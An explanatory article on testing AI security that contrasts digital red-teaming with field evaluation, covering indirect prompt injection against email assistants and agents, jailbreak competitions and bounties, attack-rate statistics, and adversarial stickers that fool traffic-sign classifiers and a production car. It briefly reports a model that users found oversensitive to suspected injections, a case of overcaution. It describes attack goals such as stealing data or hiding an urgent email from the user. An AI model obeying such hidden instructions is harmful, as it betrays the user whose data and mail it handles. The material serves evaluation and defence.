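# Testing the security of AI systems: what digital red-teaming and field evaluation each reveal

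## The kinds of test and what it means for a result to transfer

An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, sensors, safeguards and people around it in use. Developers, governments and independent researchers test the security of these systems by attacking them on screen, running them inside simulated computer networks, giving them to ordinary users, taking them on military exercises and recording what goes wrong after release. Each kind of test finds some failure modes (distinct ways a system goes wrong, such as leaking data, missing an object or exceeding its authority) and misses others. A number measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds in real operational conditions.

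### One assistant, several tests

An email assistant, for example, is a language model with access to one person's inbox, calendar and documents, which summarises messages and can draft and send replies. Its characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects the system by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites among the places where instructions can be hidden, and the theft of user data among the attackers' aims. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, only a way to get a message to it. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, the attack may not require any action by the user.

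A red team would target this weakness first. In digital red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail through its software interface. Here they might send the assistant several hundred messages with hidden instructions and count how often it forwards a private document. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal. That rate means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because a stranger who can only send mail from outside is a weaker opponent than a colleague with an account on the same network. The rate also depends on the guardrails, which are the rules about what the assistant may output or do and the mechanisms that enforce them.

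To find out how much damage a hijacked assistant could do, other testers might place it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. There they would set it capture-the-flag tasks, which require it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. In a field trial, a few hundred office workers would use the assistant on their own mail, in their own offices, while researchers recorded what went wrong. A military headquarters might try it in an exercise, a mission staged with people and equipment under near-real conditions, while an opposing team sent false messages. After release, the developer would have logs, complaints and incident reports to examine.

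### Three questions that sort the tests

The names of these tests overlap, and people use "red-teaming" for very different activities. A more useful way to distinguish the tests is by who chooses the inputs, where the system runs and how much of it is present. The table shows what is usual for each kind of test, though any single test may differ.

| Test | Who chooses the inputs | Where the system runs | How much is present |
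|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) | Test author | Simulation or copy | Usually the model alone |
| Digital red-teaming | Testers acting as attackers | Usually a copy | Model or product |
| Cyber range | Test author | Simulation | Model with tools |
| Field trial | Ordinary users | Live setting, or close to it | Product with its people |
| Exercise | Planners and an opposing team | Staged live setting | Product with its people |
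| Records after release | Users and real attackers | Live setting | Product with its people |

How testers choose inputs determines what a count of failures can mean. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that hunts for faults, which favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing that estimates future performance, which draws cases in the proportions of real use. Fault-hunting may find many faults without showing how often users will encounter them. In a study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

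Test results depend on environment fidelity, which is how closely the test surroundings, including tools and network, match those of real use. Small mismatches can have large effects. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injected prompts from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, which they supplied in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML code and 0.2% on the raw server response. The lower figures may partly reflect failed runs rather than resistance, since about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in errors, which the researchers attributed to pages too long for the model. Still, a test that supplied pages in a different format from the real product could misstate the rate by a factor of almost twenty. Simulations also risk evaluation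 awareness, in which a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested and acts differently as a result.

Tests also differ in how much of the system they include. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that most red-teaming exercises examine individual models in isolation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is in the model or in the ordinary software around it. It also notes that secure components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the system's security. For example, an assistant that obeyed 40% of injected instructions would do little harm if it could not send mail without the user's approval, provided users did not approve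 everything.

That last condition concerns people, so a test without people cannot show whether it is met. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose pilot tested the same applications at three levels. They write that a model's output has an effect only after somebody sees it, makes sense of it and acts on it.

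### From failures in a test to failures in use

Reliability engineers have a formula that connects test results to operation. In Zhao's version, the assessor lists every demand that users may make on a piece of software, marks each with 1 if the software fails on it and 0 if it does not, multiplies each mark by the frequency of that demand, and adds up the products. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups demands into separate conditions, each with its own frequency and its own probability of failure. The grouped form suits AI systems better, because the same request may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In symbols:

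$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

Here *F* is the failure rate in use, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of sessions that fall under condition *k*, and *f<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those sessions in which the system fails. Every session must fall under exactly one condition.

How often each kind of question comes up can matter as much as the system's abilities. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get correct answers about 87% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 59%.

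Red-teaming mostly estimates *f* for the attacked condition and reveals little about *p*. A field trial estimates the whole sum, but only for the conditions that occurred during the trial. If nobody attacked the assistant, the attacked condition adds nothing to the estimate, however badly the assistant would have performed under attack.

Suppose the email assistant fails in 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 40% of attacked ones. If attackers reach one session in 10,000, then 100,000 sessions will include 10 attacked ones, with about 4 failures from attacks and 100 from ordinary use. If attackers reach one session in 100, the same number of sessions will include 1,000 attacked ones, with about 400 failures from attacks and 99 from ordinary use. Attacks cause more failures than ordinary use when they reach more than about one session in 400. The red team's 40% figure is the same in both cases and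 does not indicate how often attackers will reach the assistant.

Counting failures also treats them as equally serious, which they seldom are. Schwartz and colleagues define risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. An ordinary failure of the assistant may produce a clumsy summary, while a failure under attack may result in a stolen contract, so the 4 failures under attack could matter more than the 100 ordinary ones. It therefore makes sense to do the calculation separately for each failure mode.

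Real values for both factors are scarce, but Khodayari and colleagues measured something close to them for web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. In their summarising task, closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs, and small open models in up to 8% when they received plain text. At these rates, a closed commercial model reading pages at random from that crawl would obey an injection about five times in 100 million pages.

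That figure can't be assumed to hold for an email assistant. The search looked for known phrases, so the figure is a lower bound, and the crawl under-represents pages behind a login and contains no private mail. Many of the injections were site owners' attempts to protect their content or detect AI visitors. Assistants also don't read pages at random. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular domains, so a recruiter's assistant would encounter injections more often than average. The models in the study only had to summarise a page and had no tools that could do damage.

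### Attackers move the frequencies

Zhao treats security separately from reliability because security claims need their own threat analysis. The formula shows why. Ordinary users don't write their emails to exploit a weakness, so the mix of ordinary requests stays much the same when a weakness becomes known, but attackers respond to it. Because the frequency of attack depends partly on how often attacks succeed, nobody can measure it once and treat it as a constant.

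Google's repeated scans of a public web archive provide some evidence of this movement. In April 2026 the company reported that malicious injections in the archive had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections its analysts found were crude, and they saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The analysts' explanation was that injection had long been difficult and the systems it compromised could do little of value to attackers. Google expected attacks to grow in number and sophistication because more capable assistants make them more rewarding and automation reduces the effort they take. The increase covers only three months and one type of source, so it is weak support for a forecast, but Google's reasoning does not depend on the exact figure.

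Attackers also choose among methods. Suppose a red team tries ten methods equally often, and nine never work while the tenth works 40% of the time. The average attack success rate is 4%. Once attackers learn which method works, they will use that one, and 40% of their attacks will succeed. An average over a test suite can therefore understate how often real attacks will succeed, even if every measurement in it is correct.

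The dependence of attack frequency on success rate can also help defenders. If a fix cuts the success rate from 40% to 4%, it prevents nine-tenths of successful attacks when attackers try as often as before, and more if some give up. How many give up will depend on the cost of further attempts, and sending another thousand emails costs very little.

### Possible, frequent or safer

A test may support the claim that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one system is safer than another. People often confuse these claims, although each needs different evidence.

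The easiest claim to establish is that an attack is possible, because one reproducible success is enough. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept this use of red-teaming as a kind of existence proof that needs no statistics. The finding transfers if the same route to failure is open in the deployed system. A red team that finds no failures has not shown that none exist, so CSET advises readers to treat red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions.

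To estimate a rate, testers need a sample whose relation to real use is known. As Zhao explains, they can still concentrate on hard cases if they know how common those cases are in operation and reweight the results to match. They also need to check for repetition, because two thousand sessions that share the same few users or documents contain much less information than two thousand independent ones. An analysis that ignores this will look more precise than it is.

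Claims about which system is safer cause the most trouble, because any two percentages look comparable side by side. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. In their leading example, two methods of attacking the same model had published success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better. Comparisons between two assistants are misleading in the same way if their tests allowed different numbers of attempts.

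Even a fair comparison under attack may favour the assistant that fails more often in use. Suppose assistant A, from the earlier example, fails in 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 40% of attacked ones, while assistant B fails in 0.2% and 10%. A red team will correctly find B safer under attack. But if one session in 10,000 is attacked, A fails about 104 times per 100,000 sessions and B about 201 times. If one in 100 is attacked, A fails 499 times and B 298 times. Which assistant an organisation should prefer depends on what share of its sessions are attacked and how much worse a failure under attack is than an ordinary one.

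### Red-teaming from war games to AI

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The Prussian army adopted it in 1812, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union.

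Military planners also learned how such tests go wrong. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board report for the US Department of Defense, recounts the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the battle of Midway in May 1942. The presiding admiral set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague answer. Nobody prepared for that event, and it then happened. In 1945, the British flew full-scale mock raids against a captured German air-defence system in Denmark to find out how well their electronic countermeasures had worked. The equipment was real, and the British learned a good deal from the trial even though there were no German fighters and most of the operators were inexperienced.

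Computer security took up the practice early. Karger and Schell (1974) describe in *Multics Security Evaluation* how they broke into Multics, a Honeywell operating system that the US Air Force wanted to share among users with different security clearances. They wrote that a "tiger team" of expert testers can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. They judged Multics unfit for open use by people of all clearance levels, but acceptable in a restricted setting that handled only Secret and Top Secret material. The US National Security Agency set up red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and in 1997 it played the attacker in a large Defense Department exercise, Eligible Receiver.

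The term "red-teaming" reached a wide AI audience after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. They complain that AI companies mostly probe a finished model for bad outputs, whereas a military red team questions plans and assumptions before anyone commits to them. Research on red-teaming has split between AI and conventional cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning or exploiting the software around it. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Attackers can target both the AI component of an email assistant and the software around it.

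## Digital red-teaming: how it works and what its numbers mean

Before testing the email assistant, a red team must decide whether to attack the language model, the software around it or both. This and a few other early choices determine most of what the final numbers mean. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with red-teamers. It describes a four-step process in which the team works out what could go wrong, designs tests, runs them and proposes fixes. Conventional cyber red teams also agree on formal rules of engagement with the system's owner and follow an established procedure for disclosing what they find. AI red teams often lack both, according to Sinha and colleagues.

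### An assessment step by step

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in attacking AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The organisers published the rules and results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains the attacker's text. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

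Under the threat model, contestants controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much. But contestants could not respond to what the agent did, so the competition did not cover attacks that build up over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, which seems too strong. The extra information raises the rates, but every contestant's failed experiments lower them, and a practised attacker who used only polished attacks would do better.

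The team's access matters as much as its knowledge. Some teams can inspect a model's internals, others see only what a customer sees, and many attack the model with the product's safeguards switched off. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's published test results for a model) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much safeguards can matter. Professional red-teamers supplied attacks for 129 browser environments. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, these attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with filters that screen incoming text and block dangerous actions. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 400, so neither should be quoted for the other configuration.

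Contestants then drafted an attack, watched what the agent did and revised the text, asking for grading only when they wanted it. In most scenarios the grading had two parts. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it kept the attack hidden from the user. The organisers added this second test because users tend to read only the final reply, so they can miss an attack that leaves no trace there.

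Assessments most easily go wrong at the repair and retest stages. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. With AI systems there may be no clean fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have spent over a decade studying manipulated images that fool image classifiers, and have made little progress against them. They advise treating such weaknesses as a class and putting layers of defence around the model. A retest that only replays the original messages will therefore show only that those messages no longer work. It should also include new variants, and ordinary mail, because a fix may make an assistant refuse harmless tasks such as summarising an invoice. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of its most injection-resistant models, reports that internal users complained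 that the model was oversensitive to suspected injections.

### Who does the attacking

A company's own experts know the system best, but one of Ren's interviewees said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs where the training suggests they will be, and become less creative.

Automated attackers compensate for limited insight by making many attempts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attack software made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. People can't read that many responses, so a panel of five models from five companies re-examined every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. In interviews by Ren and colleagues that predate the 2026 attack software, eleven of the red teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the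 tools then available, which some found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for each success. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its guardrails, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. SecurityWeek reported that a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Both the bounty result and the dispute depend on the definition of success. A programme that looks for universal jailbreaks may pass over narrow ones that would be enough for a real attacker.

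Public competitions bring in hundreds of people with different ideas about how to attack a system. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues that these competitions better show how defences will hold up, because real adversaries also keep inventing attacks and tailoring them to a target. But the organisers can't control who attacks which target or how hard they try.

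### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan had already run a larger competition in March and April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
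| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attack routes | Direct chat and hidden instructions | Hidden instructions only |

The two rates in the table are almost equal, but they don't show whether agents became safer in between, because the models, scenarios and rules all changed. Even within one competition, the rate depends on what the organisers divide by. Contestants in late 2025 submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for grading, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 2025 paper gives an average of 12.7% for its own contest, probably because it counts user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts.

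In the later competition, contestants successfully attacked every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. They succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Claude in 13. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping functions were easier to hijack (4.82%) than agents that operated a screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the tool-use rate. That interval is probably too narrow, because a few hundred people wrote all the attempts and often reused what had worked.

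The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates. Most of the models faced between 130 and 160 contestants each, contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the order stayed largely stable during the contest. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. Attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Claude. Contestants who practise on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one.

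### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a 1% chance per try, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

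Real tries are seldom independent, mainly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose 1% of tries against system A succeed in each of 100 scenarios. After 100 tries at each, about 63 scenarios will be broken. Against system B, every try succeeds in one scenario and none succeed in the other 99. The average is also 1%, but the same number of tries will break only one scenario. When scenarios differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many scenarios repeated tries will break.

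Anthropic's results show the same pattern. An automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, and 7.03% of the tries succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios, but would almost certainly have done so in all 40 if every scenario had carried that same risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker got through 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an even wider spread for a small open model. In 50 contests in each of 21 scenarios, the attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never won in three.

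A system can also become easier to break over repeated attempts while the average success rate per attempt stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two older Meta models and varied how randomly the models chose their words. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% over most of the range. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

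When attackers learn as they go, an early success rate can understate what they could achieve by persisting. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a method that worked and reused it. But repeated attempts also make detection more likely, as Anthropic notes, so defenders can cut the series short.

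Dependence also matters when the attempts target different victims. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 100 companies that use the same email assistant, and the message has a 1% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one company is hit, and in that case probably only one or two are. If the message works either on every copy of the assistant or on none, there is a 99% chance that no company is hit and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but an insurer or a regulator would care a great deal about whether all the companies could be hit at once.

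### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. The threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and in what proportions, and the conditions they work under, including the number of attempts. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the goals, the number of attempts and the grading match.

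The published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 differ because each test counted different attacks. The rate was 0.5% of attempts in the competition, 2.5% of attacks in the rerun and 4.7% of single tries in the test that The Decoder reported. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy drafts. The rerun used only attacks that had already worked on some model, and The Decoder's figure is for attacks that it calls very strong.

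Some of the goals used to test models are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works, which doesn't violate the relevant policies on any reasonable reading. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions gets a worse score without being less safe.

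The number of attempts can make a jailbreak method, as well as a model, look better than it is. In the same comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times at a high randomness setting and reached 83%. They used a different grader, so these two figures are not strictly comparable either, but reaching 83% without a jailbreak makes the 88% look much less impressive.

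The effect of grading errors follows from a short formula. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader more often mistakes failures for successes with one system and successes for failures with the other. When attacks rarely succeed, false alarms can outnumber real successes. If attacks succeed 0.5% of the time and the grader catches them all but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A program that checks whether an agent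 sent a file is less prone to these errors than a model that judges whether a text is harmful.

A difference in test conditions matters less when it is clear which model it favours. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a one-week bug bounty in which 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.08% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Claude models ran without their product safeguards, while the rivals ran in their production set-ups, which may have included some. This probably puts Claude at a disadvantage, so it gives no reason to doubt the ranking, although the size of the gap remains uncertain. The 0.19% cannot be compared in the same way with the 1.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in the late 2025 competition, because the scenarios were new and the bounty accepted at most one success per person for each scenario and model, which holds the rate down.

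### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A defence can do well on a fixed list of attacks because its designers knew the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against stronger attacks adapted to each target. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences whose designers had reported a 0% attack success rate. The study also included a contest against ten models and five defences. It paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

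The gap between fixed attack templates and automated search was still there in 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests, despite roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Software that searches through many versions of an attack succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8%, depending on the model, so a test with templates alone would have understated the risk at least 25-fold.

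*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published success rates of up to 98% for attacks on agents that operate a computer, but reports that hand-written versions of several headline attacks failed 40 times out of 40 on newer models. This is good evidence that old attacks become less effective on newer models, and that a high success rate from 2024 should not be quoted for a model released in 2026. It does not show how the newer models would fare against attacks adapted to them, because the hand-written templates were fixed. Even for fixed attacks, 40 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

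Tests that developers call adaptive may use attacks adapted to a model other than the one being tested. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test was trained against earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, before it was used on Claude Sonnet 5. It succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, but Anthropic warns that the two rates are not directly comparable. In the bug bounty, where people attacked both models directly, the success rate in coding scenarios fell from 3.3% to 0.1%, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

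Fixed test sets are still useful for checking that an old repair holds, until every model passes. Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark built from the spring 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Gray Swan now repeats its competition instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in their production set-ups.

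### What red teams find and what they miss

Red teams are good at finding failures that people can trigger on purpose and recognise at once, such as leaked records, forbidden text or unauthorised payments. They can also show which route of attack works best. In the spring 2025 competition, the average success rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data and 5.7% for direct chat. With enough participants, red teams also reveal weaknesses that different models share. In the later competition, one family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a company's backup model may fail to the same attack as its main one.

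Red teams are much less likely to find failures that no attacker would look for. One of Ren's interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot for which psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them. Testers can see this kind of harm only when the intended users take part, and Ren and colleagues found that red teams rarely involve them. Majumdar and colleagues add that most testing is in English and that most AI experts ignore insiders. A contest with one turn per attack will also miss manipulation that develops over weeks. Testers use cyber ranges to study separately how much damage a model could do as an attacker.

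### How organisations narrow the search

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming is only for show if nobody acts on the results. Even one reproducible failure is useful whatever the motives behind the test, as defenders of red-teaming usually argue, because an engineer who can replay the attack on the email assistant can start on a repair without knowing how often attackers will use it. But this argument assumes that the red team is allowed to look where the failures are, and that the organisation wants to hear about them.

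The interviews by Ren and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. Eleven participants said that red-teaming starts only after the software has been built, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another participant, testing weather-prediction software with colleagues, found that they could pause the sensors connected to it. The red team could reproduce the failure, but the defenders could not repair it, and the leadership angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

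The scope of a test can shrink before testing begins. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. His manager also told him to skip methods already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed those, although a retest is meant to check whether they have. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

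Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The participants all worked in China, more than half had less than a year's experience in red-teaming, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. But the incentives the participants describe are not unique to China, since any company that tests a finished product shortly before launch has a reason to hope that testers find few problems.

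## From digital images to real roads: attacks on machine vision

A digital attack on a vision model (a model that interprets images) changes the image file, while a physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera. An email assistant receives an attacker's message exactly as written, but a pattern printed and stuck on a road sign has to be photographed from a moving car in whatever light there is. Success rates for digital and physical attacks can therefore differ widely. Even a physical attack that fools the model may not affect the car, because other software processes the model's output before the car brakes.

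### From pixels to printed signs

A sign classifier uses an image's pixel values to score each kind of sign, then picks the one with the highest score. An attacker can fool it by working out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the correct sign's score, then changing every pixel in that direction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the correct sign leads by 5 points. If an unnoticeable change to each pixel cuts the lead by 0.001 points, changing them all cuts it by 10, and the classifier picks the wrong sign. In real models the effects don't add up this exactly, but for small changes they come close enough for the method to work.

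This calculation requires access to the model's internals, which carmakers keep secret. Attackers therefore design a pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the car's model. The cross-model success rate is the share of attempts in which a pattern works on a model other than the substitute.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that printing and photographing a pattern distort its colours, a change of viewpoint alters its shape, and the light affects its brightness and contrast. Physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes to the image than digital ones. A faraway sign covers only a few pixels, so fine details of the pattern blur together. The camera's software may then adjust the exposure, sharpen the picture and compress it.

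Attackers compensate by designing a pattern against many simulated views. Ji and colleagues, for example, varied the rotation by up to 15 degrees and the brightness by up to 20%. They also confined the pattern to the edge of the sign, because drivers look at the middle. They report success rates of up to 90% and say that printed versions kept working across different distances and angles. A pattern designed this way may not work at a steeper angle or after dark.

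The choice of model can matter as much as the printing. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested three classifier designs, each trained once on American signs and once on German signs, and attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One classifier read an altered stop sign on screen as a 45 mph limit with 99.99% confidence but, according to the table of results, never made that mistake with the printed sign.

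The smallest design, trained on American signs, misread both a subtly and a conspicuously altered stop sign 100% of the time. When trained on German signs, the same design misread the subtly altered sign 1.7% of the time and the conspicuously altered one 39% of the time. Many earlier papers tested their attacks only on the small American classifier or one other standard model. Pavlitska and colleagues found that these standard models were easier to fool than general-purpose image classifiers, so the rates in those papers probably overstate the risk to other models.

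### From stickers to a real car

Altered images that fool classifiers first attracted wide attention in 2013. In July 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier misread it. The same month, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that a moving camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and that a pattern that works from one fails from most others.

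The argument held for patterns designed for a single view, but attackers had begun designing patterns for many views. By December, three of the four sceptics had published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which included printed stop signs that a detection model missed.

These experiments used research models, but Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. The team, from the car-electronics supplier Harman, started with about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. They showed the signs on a television screen, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 metres, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views. They chose a final set by hand, printed it at full size and drove past it at 30 to 70 km/h on a test range in Israel's Negev desert. About 40% of the printed signs fooled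 the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

This result disproves the claim that a moving camera always defeats such attacks, at least for that car. But the 40% applies only to signs that had survived the selection, so it is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could achieve by screening patterns before printing them, but not to how altered signs perform in general. The figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues defined success. They counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the wrong limit they had chosen or if its recognition system froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car displayed nothing.

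### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of commercial cars. Its attacks aimed to hide signs, so an attack counted as a success if the car missed the sign. The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used.

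The team chose three published attacks that had already worked, in printed form, on models other than the one they were designed for. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, against the models they were designed to fool, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the later failures.

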